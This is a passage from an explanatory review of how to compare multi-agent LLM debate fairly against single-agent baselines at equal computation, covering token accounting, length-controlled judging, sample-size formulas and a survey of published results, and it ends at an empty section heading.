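Tran and Kiela match the requested thinking budget across the debate and single-agent arms, which they argue is the only quantity an outside researcher can control. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the two arms can still do different amounts of thinking within the same budget.

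They also tried to get the single agent to use more of its budget. The longer-thinking prompt asks the model to identify ambiguities in the question, suggest at least two interpretations, choose the most likely one, and then answer. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking from 1,687 tokens to 3,000, still below the 4,390 used by debate. The prompt mainly helped the Gemini models and often lowered Qwen3's scores. It also changes what the model thinks about, so a higher score could come from considering several interpretations rather than from the extra tokens. It is a reasonable additional baseline, but it can't show how the original single agent would have performed with more thinking.

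### Hidden tokens and different tokenisers

Hidden reasoning can make up most of the cost of an answer. *Predictive Auditing* describes a call to a reasoning model that used 2,624 tokens for hidden reasoning and a little over 300 for the answer. Counting only the visible answer would miss nearly nine tenths of the output.

Users can't directly check the provider's count of hidden tokens. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted outside auditor verify it from a coded record of those tokens, without publishing the reasoning. In tests, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. These papers examine what providers could do, and the possibility of padding is not evidence that it happens. For an experiment on a closed model, the provider's count is usually still the best number available, and the paper should report it as the provider's claim.

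The same paragraph can also come to a different number of tokens in each model family, because each has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Tran and Kiela count 10 tokens for every 7 visible words from Gemini, based on Google's documentation. OpenAI's rule of thumb is 4 tokens for every 3 words. For a text of 251 words, the first ratio gives 359 tokens and the second 335, a difference of 7%. The difference can be larger for code or languages other than English.

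Differences between tokenisers hardly matter if both arms use the same model. Ferreira and colleagues recounted every stored conversation with each model's own tokeniser, so their ratios compare counts in the same unit. If a debate mixes models from different companies, adding their tokens together mixes units. Measuring cost in money avoids that problem, as does counting words or characters if the question is how much text a judge reads.

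### Drafts that nobody reads

The number of words in the record leaves out every draft that the judge never sees.

If Khan and colleagues' debaters choose every argument by best-of-16 sampling, they write 96 drafts over three rounds, and the judge reads six of them. By OpenAI's rule, a 150-word argument is about 200 tokens, so the judge reads about 1,200 tokens and the debaters write about 19,200, not counting any private reasoning.

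The selecting model must also read the drafts. If it scores each one in a separate call, and each call includes a 200-token question and the debate so far, it reads 76,800 tokens over the three rounds. For every token the judge reads, the system writes 16 and the selecting model reads 64.

The debaters also have to read the source text. An average story in Michael and colleagues' experiment is about 6,900 tokens long. The provider bills a debate for about 42,000 tokens of story if it charges for the prompt once per set of 16 drafts, or about 665,000 if it charges for every draft. A consultant who writes three 300-word arguments, also with best-of-16, produces a record of the same length and writes the same 19,200 tokens, but the provider bills for half as much reading because the consultant needs only three sets of drafts.

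Researchers also select between whole systems. A team may try twenty arrangements of agents and publish the best one without counting the other nineteen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over twenty designs in which none had a real advantage. An evaluation that ignored the search wrongly found a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that accounted for it.

### What a paper should report

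Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a reporting card that covers thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples and the use of outside tools. A paper using the card states whether its experimenters controlled each quantity, matched it approximately, only measured it, or did not report it. The card also includes the resources used in any search over designs. Judged debates need a few more numbers, because the amount of text the judge reads can differ greatly from the amount the debaters produce.

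The table lists the quantities a paper should report for each arm, averaged per question, and what a reader would miss if each were the only one reported.

| Measure | What to report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | All calls, including selectors, judges and failed attempts | How long each call is |
| Output tokens | Visible and hidden output, listed separately | Everything the models read |
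| Thinking tokens | The cap, the average actually used, who counted it, and how often a call hit the cap | Prompts and the messages agents exchange |
| Input tokens | Cached and uncached input, listed separately | The higher price of writing |
| Money | Total cost, with the prices and the date | Computation on the researchers' own machines |
| Elapsed time | Waiting time, with the hardware and the number of parallel calls | Work done in parallel |
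| Context window | The limit, the largest call, and the share of empty or cut-off answers | Total use across calls |
| Words in the record | Average length as well as the limit | Discarded drafts and private reasoning |

Averages can hide a few very long debates, so researchers should also report the spread. They should leave unmeasured quantities blank instead of estimating them, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's card requires.

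## How can the arms be made equal?

An experimenter can't make a debate and a single agent equal in every resource at once. In the earlier worked example, three agents debating over three rounds matched nine independent samples in calls, about twelve in cost and almost twenty-two in total tokens. Each choice gives the single agent a different number of samples, so each can tilt the result towards one side.

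### Equal calls

The simplest design compares a nine-call debate with a vote over nine samples, as Huang and colleagues did. The experimenter knows the number of calls in advance and needs no token log. If the debate does better than the vote, extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

Giving both arms the same number of calls does not equalise the length of each call or the amount each agent reads. Debaters usually read far more, so matching calls tends to favour debate. With reasoning models, it can favour the single agent instead. In Ferreira and colleagues' corrected runs, the nine single-agent samples used more tokens than the debates.

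### An equal cap on thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela gave every system the same total thinking budget. In the debate arm, two debaters shared this budget, each answering the question and then criticising the other's answer. The budget caps how much each arm can think, but the arms may still differ in how much they actually think and read.

A small cap can leave every agent with too few tokens to answer well, so the same debate can look far worse than a single agent at one cap and about equal at a larger one. On the curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, a single agent with 512 tokens scores 86.7%, while four calls sharing those tokens get 128 each and score less than 1% each. With 2,048 tokens in total, each of the four calls gets 512 and scores 86.7%, against 87.4% for a single agent with the full amount.

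In Tran and Kiela's ensemble, several workers answer independently on equal shares of the budget and a judge picks one answer. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the ensemble scored 33.3% with a cap of 1,000 tokens, compared with 41.8% for the single agent. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the ensemble scored 42.0% and the single agent 42.6%.

Tran and Kiela's debate system fits this pattern less well. With a cap of 100 tokens, it averaged 37.0% against the single agent's 29.0%, but the lead was gone by 500 tokens. They say no system reasons usefully on 100 tokens. Debate's extra calls may have helped just by giving the model more chances to write an answer.

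When the cap is large, the single agent stops early and leaves part of its budget unused. Asking it to think longer changes how it reasons as well as how much. A cleaner remedy is to use the rest of the budget for more independent attempts and take a vote among their answers.

### Equal tokens actually spent

To match the arms on actual token use, an experimenter can run the debate first, count its tokens, and then draw as many single-agent samples as fit within that total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and used an average of 19,571 tokens per question. One sample used 874, so the debate used as many tokens as about 22.4 samples.

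A vote can't include 0.4 of a sample, but the token counts don't have to match exactly as long as the difference doesn't favor the researcher's claim. To claim that debate beats voting, a researcher needs a vote that used at least as many tokens, which here means 23 samples. A claim that debate added nothing requires only a vote that used no more tokens and scored at least as high. A vote over the agents' opening answers stays within that token limit and needs no extra calls.

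Giving the single agent extra samples to vote over may not help it much, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The same tokens might help more in one longer chain of reasoning, or in a vote over a few long chains. So even if a debate beats a vote at equal tokens, a single agent that uses those tokens differently might still match or beat the debate.

### Equal money

Wang and colleagues write the cost of a run as

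cost = *a* × input tokens + *b* × output tokens

where *a* and *b* are the provider's prices. The ratio between them determines the size of the baseline. In the worked example, the match was about twelve samples with writing at five times the price of reading. At eight times the price it is eleven, and it keeps falling towards nine as the ratio rises, so equal money is kinder to debate than equal total tokens wherever reading is the cheaper of the two.

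Money is also the natural measure when an arm mixes models. Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which one model proposes steps towards a solution and another scores them, on 100 puzzles that ask for a way to make 24 from four given numbers. At August 2023 prices, the system cost $159.87 to run with GPT-4 in both roles and solved 76% of the puzzles. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, it cost $33.53 and solved 72%. Comparing token counts would miss most of that saving.

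### Equal record length

If a judge decides the outcome, the experimenter can match the length of the two records, as Khan and colleagues did with their 900-word limit. The records can still differ in the information they contain and the computation used to produce them.

Making the transcripts the same length also gives each debater half as many words as a consultant. In a 900-word transcript, a consultant has room for a 600-word argument, but a debater, with 450 words, does not. If every advocate gets 900 words, the debate's judge reads twice as much as the consultancy's judge, unless the comparison arm contains two independent consultancies, one for each answer.

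The length of individual turns can affect a judge separately from the length of the whole record. In an experiment in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), AI judges ranked generated job interviews after being told to ignore length. Longer interviews ranked very slightly lower, but interviews with longer turns ranked higher, and turn length had the stronger effect. Such a preference might favor a consultant who writes 300 words at a time over debaters who write 150, even if both records are 900 words long. Job interviews are very different from debates, so this result is a reason to test the judge for the preference, but not enough to justify correcting for it.

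### Whole curves instead of one matched point

All of these designs compare the arms at a single budget, and a different arm may win at another. Wang and colleagues gave an early example of comparing over a range of budgets. They ran seven reasoning strategies on five benchmarks and plotted accuracy against the number of calls, then against the number of tokens, so readers can see which strategy is more accurate at each budget.

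Their plots also show where debate falls behind self-consistency. With six agents, the first six calls of a debate are independent samples, so the two lines coincide. From the seventh call, each agent reads the others' answers, so the cost per call jumps, and accuracy rises more slowly than it does with further independent samples. Self-consistency ended up ahead on four benchmarks and at least level on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts.

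The more complex method sometimes does better at equal budgets. On the number puzzles with GPT-4, self-consistency levelled off early, and Tree of Thoughts scored far higher at every budget large enough to run it. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did worse than self-consistency.

Wang and colleagues also separated methods that had different information. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and tries again, depends heavily on an oracle that tells it when it has reached the right answer. They argue that a method with an oracle should be compared only with baselines that also have one. Likewise, if the agents in a debate can run code or search the web, the single-agent baseline should be able to as well.

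Their debate had a single arrangement of agents and rounds, and another arrangement would have produced a different line. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) varied the arrangement too, running 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B. They measured cost as the estimated processing time per question, including the time to move the model's weights from memory. They drew the Pareto front, which joins the configurations that no other configuration beats on both cost and accuracy. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%, compared with 68.7% for the best vote, over ten samples.

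Picking the best configuration introduces its own bias. Every measured score contains some luck, and the highest of many scores probably contains more good luck than most. An experimenter can vary the number of agents and rounds in a debate but only the number of samples in a vote, so debate gets more chances at a lucky high score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends choosing a configuration on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest, or fitting a rising curve through all the scores instead of taking the highest ones.

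### Adjusting for length after the fact

Sometimes the answers already exist and one arm's are longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known statistical correction for this. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an AI judge to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. Chatbots could raise their scores by writing more. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

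Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the chatbot) = logistic(*M* + *φ* × tanh(*L*/*s*) + *D*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. *M* is the difference between the two models. *L* is the difference in length between their answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of *L*. The tanh function flattens out, so an extra hundred words matters less when the gap in length is already large. *φ* is the strength of the judge's response to length, and *D* accounts for instructions that suit the baseline or the chatbot better. Once the regression has estimated these terms, the researcher sets *L* to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were the same length.

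For debate, let *M* be the difference between the debate's answer and the single agent's, and leave out *D*. Suppose *M* is 0.1, *φ* is 0.8 and the debate's answers are one standard deviation longer. The predicted win rate is then logistic(0.1 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 67%. Setting *L* to zero lowers it to logistic(0.1), or 52%, so most of the debate's lead is associated with its longer answers.

On AlpacaEval, the correction moved the win rate of the concise version of GPT-4 from 22.9% to 41.9% and that of the detailed version from 64.3% to 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement was weak (*p* = 0.07).

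Later researchers have used similar regressions elsewhere. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) applies one to scores instead of pairwise choices, with terms for method, model and text length. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, the judges' ratings rose with length, but adding a length term barely changed the estimates of favouritism. This is a reason to report results with and without the adjustment. But the correction does not remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

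A correction estimated on one task may not suit another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divides the items in each of six datasets into four groups by length. The relationship between length and judges' accuracy differed across datasets, and accuracy did not simply fall as the texts grew longer.

The regression also needs the length difference to vary across questions. If every debate answer is about 300 words longer than the single agent's, the data don't show what the judge does when the lengths are equal, so the adjusted figure is an extrapolation.

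An alternative is to average the debate's win rate on questions where its answer is longer with its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. This works badly when one group is small. If the debate's answer is shorter on only 20 of 1,000 questions, those 20 count for half the score.

Dubois and colleagues found a more worrying failure by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The real win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because nearly all the bad answers were short and the regression treated their failure as an effect of length. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced the figure to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the real rate. Debate experiments can produce similar data by accident. If the agents run out of room and return empty answers, as some of Ferreira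 and colleagues' did, a length adjustment will partly discount the failures.

### When a better argument needs more words

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator: the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict, and they want to remove that effect. This makes sense if the extra words are filler, but in a debate they may be what makes the answer better.

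Suppose a judge compares a debate's answers with a single agent's on 1,000 questions. On 500 of them, a debater spots a missing step, the group adds it, and the final answer is 80 words longer. The judge prefers the debate's answer on 90% of these. On the other 500, the debate changes nothing, the answers are equally long, and the judge picks each answer half the time. Debate wins 70% overall. The length adjustment lowers this to 50%, because debate had no advantage on the questions where the lengths were equal, and so removes the real benefit of adding the missing steps.

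If the 80 words had been padding and the judge preferred long answers, the lengths and verdicts could have been the same, so no regression on those two quantities can distinguish the cases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* points out that more informative answers are usually longer.

Other evidence can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. If the questions have known answers, a program can score the final answers without a judge. Otherwise, the researcher can test the judge with padded and shortened answers, as Soumik did. If the judge gives no credit for padding, its preference for the debate's longer answers probably reflects their content, and adjusting for length would do more harm than good.

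A judged debate has the same problem even with an answer key, because the key shows whether the judge was right but not why. A quotation that exposes a false claim also lengthens the record, so an experimenter who regresses the judge's accuracy on record length may remove the effect of the quotation along with the effect of length.

### Untuned baselines and padding

Two arms with identical budgets can still be unequal if the experimenters spent far more time refining the debate prompts than the single agent's. In Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, with a cap of 10,000 tokens, the standard single agent scored 33.8%, debate scored 35.4%, and the single agent with the longer-thinking prompt scored 36.9%. Changing one prompt was enough to put the single agent ahead of debate. These gaps are small enough to be partly noise, but many reported leads are no larger.

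Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a more extreme case from Ke and colleagues. Their multi-agent method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it and 2.4 points behind in a later audit. The prompts may not be the only reason for the reversal, but developers have more incentive to improve their own system than the baselines.

Padding the shorter arm equalises the length of the text but adds no information. It will also raise or lower that arm's score depending on whether the judge likes long answers, so the comparison will partly reflect the padding.

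Irrelevant text is useful as a separate control. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo debate, a program replaces every message from another agent with one from a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length in characters. The agents read as much text as in a real debate but learn nothing relevant from it. If the real debate scores higher, the content of the messages probably matters. Matching the number of characters did not always match the number of tokens. The placebo used about 2% fewer tokens than the real debate on MMLU-Pro, but 48% more on a task that split the evidence between the agents.

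### How many questions are enough?

Both arms should answer the same questions. Score each question +1 if only the debate gets it right, −1 if only the single agent does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the accuracy gap *d*. If *p* is the share of questions on which exactly one arm is right, the scores have variance *p* − *d*². The number of questions needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* − *d*²) / *d*²

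The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d* if there is one. With *p* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1991 / 0.0009, or about 1,700 questions.

| True gap | Questions needed if *p* = 0.10 | Questions needed if *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 | 149 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,735 |
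| 2 points | 1,953 | 3,913 |
| 1 point | 7,833 | 15,673 |

Giving the arms the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the arms answered different questions and each scored about 70%, detecting a three-point gap would take about 3,700 questions per arm.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis gives realistic values of *p*. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent got 124 right that their sequential multi-agent system got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. So *p* was 0.17 and *d* was 0.044, and a study would need about 660 questions to detect such a gap reliably. For Qwen3-30B the counts were 96 and 60, so *p* was 0.13 and *d* was 0.031, and a study would need about 1,100 questions. Both gaps are statistically significant under a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the questions on which the arms differ.

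Many experiments are smaller than this. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark, which is enough to detect a gap of about 12 points if *p* is 0.20. Wunderlich and colleagues used 1,000, enough to detect a gap of about 4 points. Their debate scored 1.3 points higher than the vote, and confirming that gap would take about 9,300 questions at the same *p*.

Some of the disagreement between arms is due to chance, because a model that answers the same question twice may be right only once. Averaging each arm's scores over several runs reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

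### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A study with too few questions can miss a real gap. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 250-question experiment, debate scored 1.5 points below the voting curve at the same token count, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 points above. The difference is not significant, but debate could still be several points worse or a few points better, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls it "a bound, not an equivalence." The interval does make a lead of more than 3.5 points for debate unlikely, which may be enough for a buyer deciding whether to pay for it.

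An equivalence test checks whether the gap between the methods is small enough to ignore. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, say three points either way. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that debate is more than three points better and the other against the hypothesis that it is more than three points worse. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses, they can call the methods equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −3 and +3.

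Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's result would fail that test. If *p* is 0.20 and the true gap is exactly zero, a study needs about 1,900 questions for an 80% chance of passing. That is slightly more than it needs to detect a three-point difference. If the true gap is one or two points, the study needs even more questions to pass.

### A procedure to follow

1. State the claim and choose which resource to match before seeing any scores. Total tokens or money suit agents that solve problems together. A judged debate needs a limit on the record as well, and a log of the computation behind it.
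2. Give both arms the same model, source texts and tools. If one arm can check its answers with a program, the other should have the program too.
3. Tune the prompts of both arms with the same number of attempts, on questions that will not appear in the test.
4. Run about 200 questions as a pilot to estimate *p* and the tokens each arm uses. Raise any cap that many calls run into.
5. Choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and the equivalence margin if the aim is to show that the arms are equal. Calculate *n* from them.
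6. Run the debate on the test questions, save the opening answers and log every token.
7. Run the single agent on the same questions at several budgets, from one answer up to at least what the debate spent. Include votes over independent samples and, where the model allows it, longer reasoning.
8. Compare the debate with a vote over its own opening answers, and then with the single agent's whole curve at the debate's cost. To get an interval for each gap, redraw the questions at random with replacement a few thousand times and recalculate both arms, including the curve, on each draw.
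9. If a judge compares the answers, test it with padded and shortened versions. Report the win rate with and without the length adjustment.
10. If the debate is ahead, run the placebo debate to check that the content of the messages made the difference.
11. Publish the scores at every budget, including those where the preferred method lost, and state which resources remained unequal and by how much.

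## Does multi-agent debate still win when computation is equal?

Debate usually doesn't win when computation is equal. It often beats a single answer by several points, but most of that lead disappears when the single agent gets the same computation, either to vote over multiple samples or to think longer. In a few experiments debate stays ahead, usually by one to five points.

### The first equal-call tests

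In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that a nine-call debate scored lower than a vote over nine independent samples on grade-school maths. Wunderlich and colleagues point out that the study tried only one arrangement of agents on one fairly easy benchmark, so a better arrangement might have done better on harder questions.

Two papers from 2024 added to the doubt. Qineng Wang and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* that one agent with a strong prompt nearly matched the best method of discussion among agents, but their comparison focused on prompts rather than budgets. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues compared debate systems with other methods under many settings in *Should we be going MAD?* Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later extracted 28 comparisons from their tables. On average, debate matched a single answer and scored 2.1 points below methods that sample the model repeatedly.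 The extraction found no stated rule for matching resources, so these figures show how debate did against a stronger baseline, not necessarily at an equal budget.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li made a cleaner comparison between a five-agent debate and a majority vote over the same agents' opening answers. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for the debate and 74.7% for the vote. Compared only with a single answer, debate would appear to add 4.5 points.

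Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses these results to split a debate's gain into three pieces instead of two:

debate − single answer = (vote with one sample per agent − single answer) + (vote at the debate's token count − vote with one sample per agent) + (debate − vote at the debate's token count)

The first bracket is the effect of making several attempts, and the second is the effect of using the debate's remaining tokens for more attempts. Only the third is the effect of coordination. In Choi and colleagues' data, the first bracket is 7.6 points and the other two add up to −3.1. More samples seldom hurt a vote that is already helping, so the second bracket is probably not negative, which would make the coordination effect −3.1 points or worse.

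### Nine votes in 23 small models

Ferreira and colleagues compared a nine-call debate with a vote over nine independent answers. They tested 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They chose small models because leading models get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, so debate has little to improve. Both methods used the same spread of temperatures, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Each task had 100 questions, and the table gives average accuracy over the 23 models.

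| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. There was almost no room for improvement on arithmetic. But debate lost its lead against a vote among nine answers. The vote was 2.3 points ahead on CommonsenseQA, and the two methods were less than a point apart on the other three tasks.

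On a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and three other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims that could be judged from the article, 54.6% were right in a single biography, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% in nine independent biographies pooled. Free text can't be combined by a simple majority vote, so part of the nine-point margin over debate may come from how Ferreira and colleagues pooled the biographies, which makes this task weaker evidence than the four with fixed answers.

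The debating agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. In a separate test with ten mixed teams of models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Reading other agents' answers therefore helps, and a two-round debate gets nearly all of the benefit. But voting over nine independent answers helps about as much.

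### When messages use up the room to think

Nguyen and colleagues matched the size of each agent's context window instead of the number of calls. A debater's window must also hold the other agents' messages. The study tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using seven window sizes and various group sizes. In each of the 980 combinations, it compared a vote over *n* samples with a debate among *n* agents.

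The vote scored at least as high as the debate in 93% of the 980 combinations. This figure includes ties and very small leads, so the paired significance test is more informative. The vote was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and the debate in 0.5% (about five), while the remaining 42.5% showed no clear difference. A single agent answering once did at least as well as the debating group in 47% of the combinations.

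The size of the gap depends almost entirely on the window. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the vote led by 42.0 points when the window was 1,200 tokens, or by 13.7 points after excluding runs where the messages left so little space that the agents fell back on a minimum allowance. The lead was under one point at 6,000 tokens, and from there to 32,000 tokens Nguyen and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. The overall figure of 57% therefore depends on which windows they tested, and the share of ties would have been larger if they had tested more wide ones.

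The design also favoured debate by giving it more calls for the same *n*. The debating agents revised their answers once after reading one another's, while the independent samplers each wrote a single answer. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the revision added between 0 and 6.7 points. Even so, debate scored significantly higher only about five times.

### Matching the tokens actually spent

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's equal-token experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7% and voting scored 58.1%. Voting had been measured only up to 16 samples, which used 13,982 tokens, compared with 19,571 for the debate. A later run with 24 samples covered the debate's full token count, and the debate's deficit grew from 1.5 points to 2.6, which is still too small to distinguish from zero with 250 questions.

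In the logs, all five debating agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Someone who trusts unanimous answers would therefore be misled about seven times as often by debate as by independent samples.

The placebo debate, in which agents read messages about unrelated questions, scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate. So the content of the messages made little measurable difference, although a test of this size would miss an effect of a few points.

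The same experiment included mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model write answers, later copies read all of them and write improved ones, and a last call produces the final answer, without voting or debate. At equal tokens, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the voting curve, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 11.8 points below.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also planned to compare debate with a single agent that thinks for longer. But Llama 3.1 8B has no thinking mode, and prompting it to think more produced slightly fewer tokens than the ordinary prompt (1,120 against 1,172). The experiment can therefore distinguish the effect of coordination from that of extra attempts, but not from that of extra thinking.

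### Debate against one longer chain of thought

Tran and Kiela tested the effect of extra thinking directly by giving every system the same cap on thinking tokens. They used questions from FRAMES and those from MuSiQue that require four linked facts. Another model graded each final answer against the correct one.

Besides debate, the sequential system and the ensemble, they tried two more multi-agent designs. In the subtask system, a planner splits the question into roughly independent parts and workers solve them at the same time. In the roles system, two workers try to solve the whole question, one collects the relevant facts and one looks for pitfalls, and a last call combines what they wrote. These are the average accuracies over four models and both sets of questions:

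| Thinking-token cap | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Single agent, longer-thinking prompt | 33.7% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scores three points higher than debate, the best of the five multi-agent designs. At 10,000 tokens, debate, roles and the ensemble nearly match the single agent. Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent is the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every token cap above 100.

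The averages hide a difference between models. The next table shows debate's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | FRAMES, cap 1,000 | FRAMES, cap 10,000 | MuSiQue, cap 1,000 | MuSiQue, cap 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −2.4 | −2.3 | −3.6 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −5.1 | −1.2 | −9.2 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.4 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
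| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.2 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +3.0 |

With the larger cap, debate lost all four comparisons on the two open models and won all four on the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash used extra thinking tokens in its MuSiQue debates, which could explain debate's small lead there. But Qwen3 also used more tokens in its FRAMES debates, and debate still lost.

The best case for debate in these results is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate led the plain single agent by 3.0 to 5.1 points at all five caps from 500 upwards. Tran and Kiela treat systems as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, which makes ties too easy to declare when both systems answered the same questions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Tran and Kiela used for their error analysis, and debate and the single agent disagreed on a fifth of them, a paired comparison could reliably detect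 a gap of about 3.6 points. Debate's lead may well be real, since it stayed within that 3.0 to 5.1 point range at all five caps.

Debate's lead shrinks, though, when the single agent gets the longer-thinking prompt. Its lead over that version was 1.2 points at 500 tokens, 3.0 at 1,000, −0.1 at 2,000, 1.5 at 5,000 and 2.2 at 10,000. Debate apparently helped Gemini 2.5 Pro partly by making it consider more than one reading of the question, which a change of prompt can also do in a single call.

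Tran and Kiela also compared several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue with no cap on thinking. Newer models did better, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequential system. They did not include debate in this test, so it is unclear whether its lead grows with stronger models. Rewording the questions also affected scores. When a model thoroughly reworded the MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-agent score at a cap of 1,000 rose from 33.1% to 35.8%, a difference as large as many of the gaps between systems.

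### Teams of different models

Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so defenders of debate have often suggested mixing models. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by having 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds. For comparison, they took a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models, in the same proportions.

The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). In a second run on different questions, the gap was 0.93 points. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team and its own vote.

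Teams with stronger members scored higher. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%, and mixed teams scored in line with the strength of their members. In 19 cases on the knowledge tasks, a weak or middling team of different models beat its own best member by at least ten points after debating. A plain vote among the same models gained more on average in those cases, 16.4 points against 13.5 for debate, so the teams could have had the benefit of combining different models without debating.

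Debate did better against voting as the teams grew. With teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate did about as well as a vote over fifteen samples. When the weakest model appeared twice, debate beat the vote on MMLU by 2.8 points. This was debate's only significant lead among the mixed teams, and it could be due to chance because so many settings were tested.

Giving identical models different personalities lowered their debate scores. Ferreira and colleagues instructed each agent to reason in a particular style, including one as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and picked the three most dissimilar styles for each model. Debates with personalities scored 88.5% on GSM8K, against 91.2% without them, and 73.9% on CommonsenseQA, against 78.3%. Three nearly identical personalities did even more harm, lowering the CommonsenseQA score by 7.3 points, which suggests the problem isn't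 that the agents are too different to follow one another's arguments. Playing any role at all seems to hurt small models' performance.

Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested, was an exception. Its debates with personalities beat its own nine-sample vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. Ferreira and colleagues call this an anecdote because it comes from one model on 100 questions per task. It fits their finding that stronger models lose less from playing a role, but what much larger models would do is still unknown.

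### Two results in debate's favour

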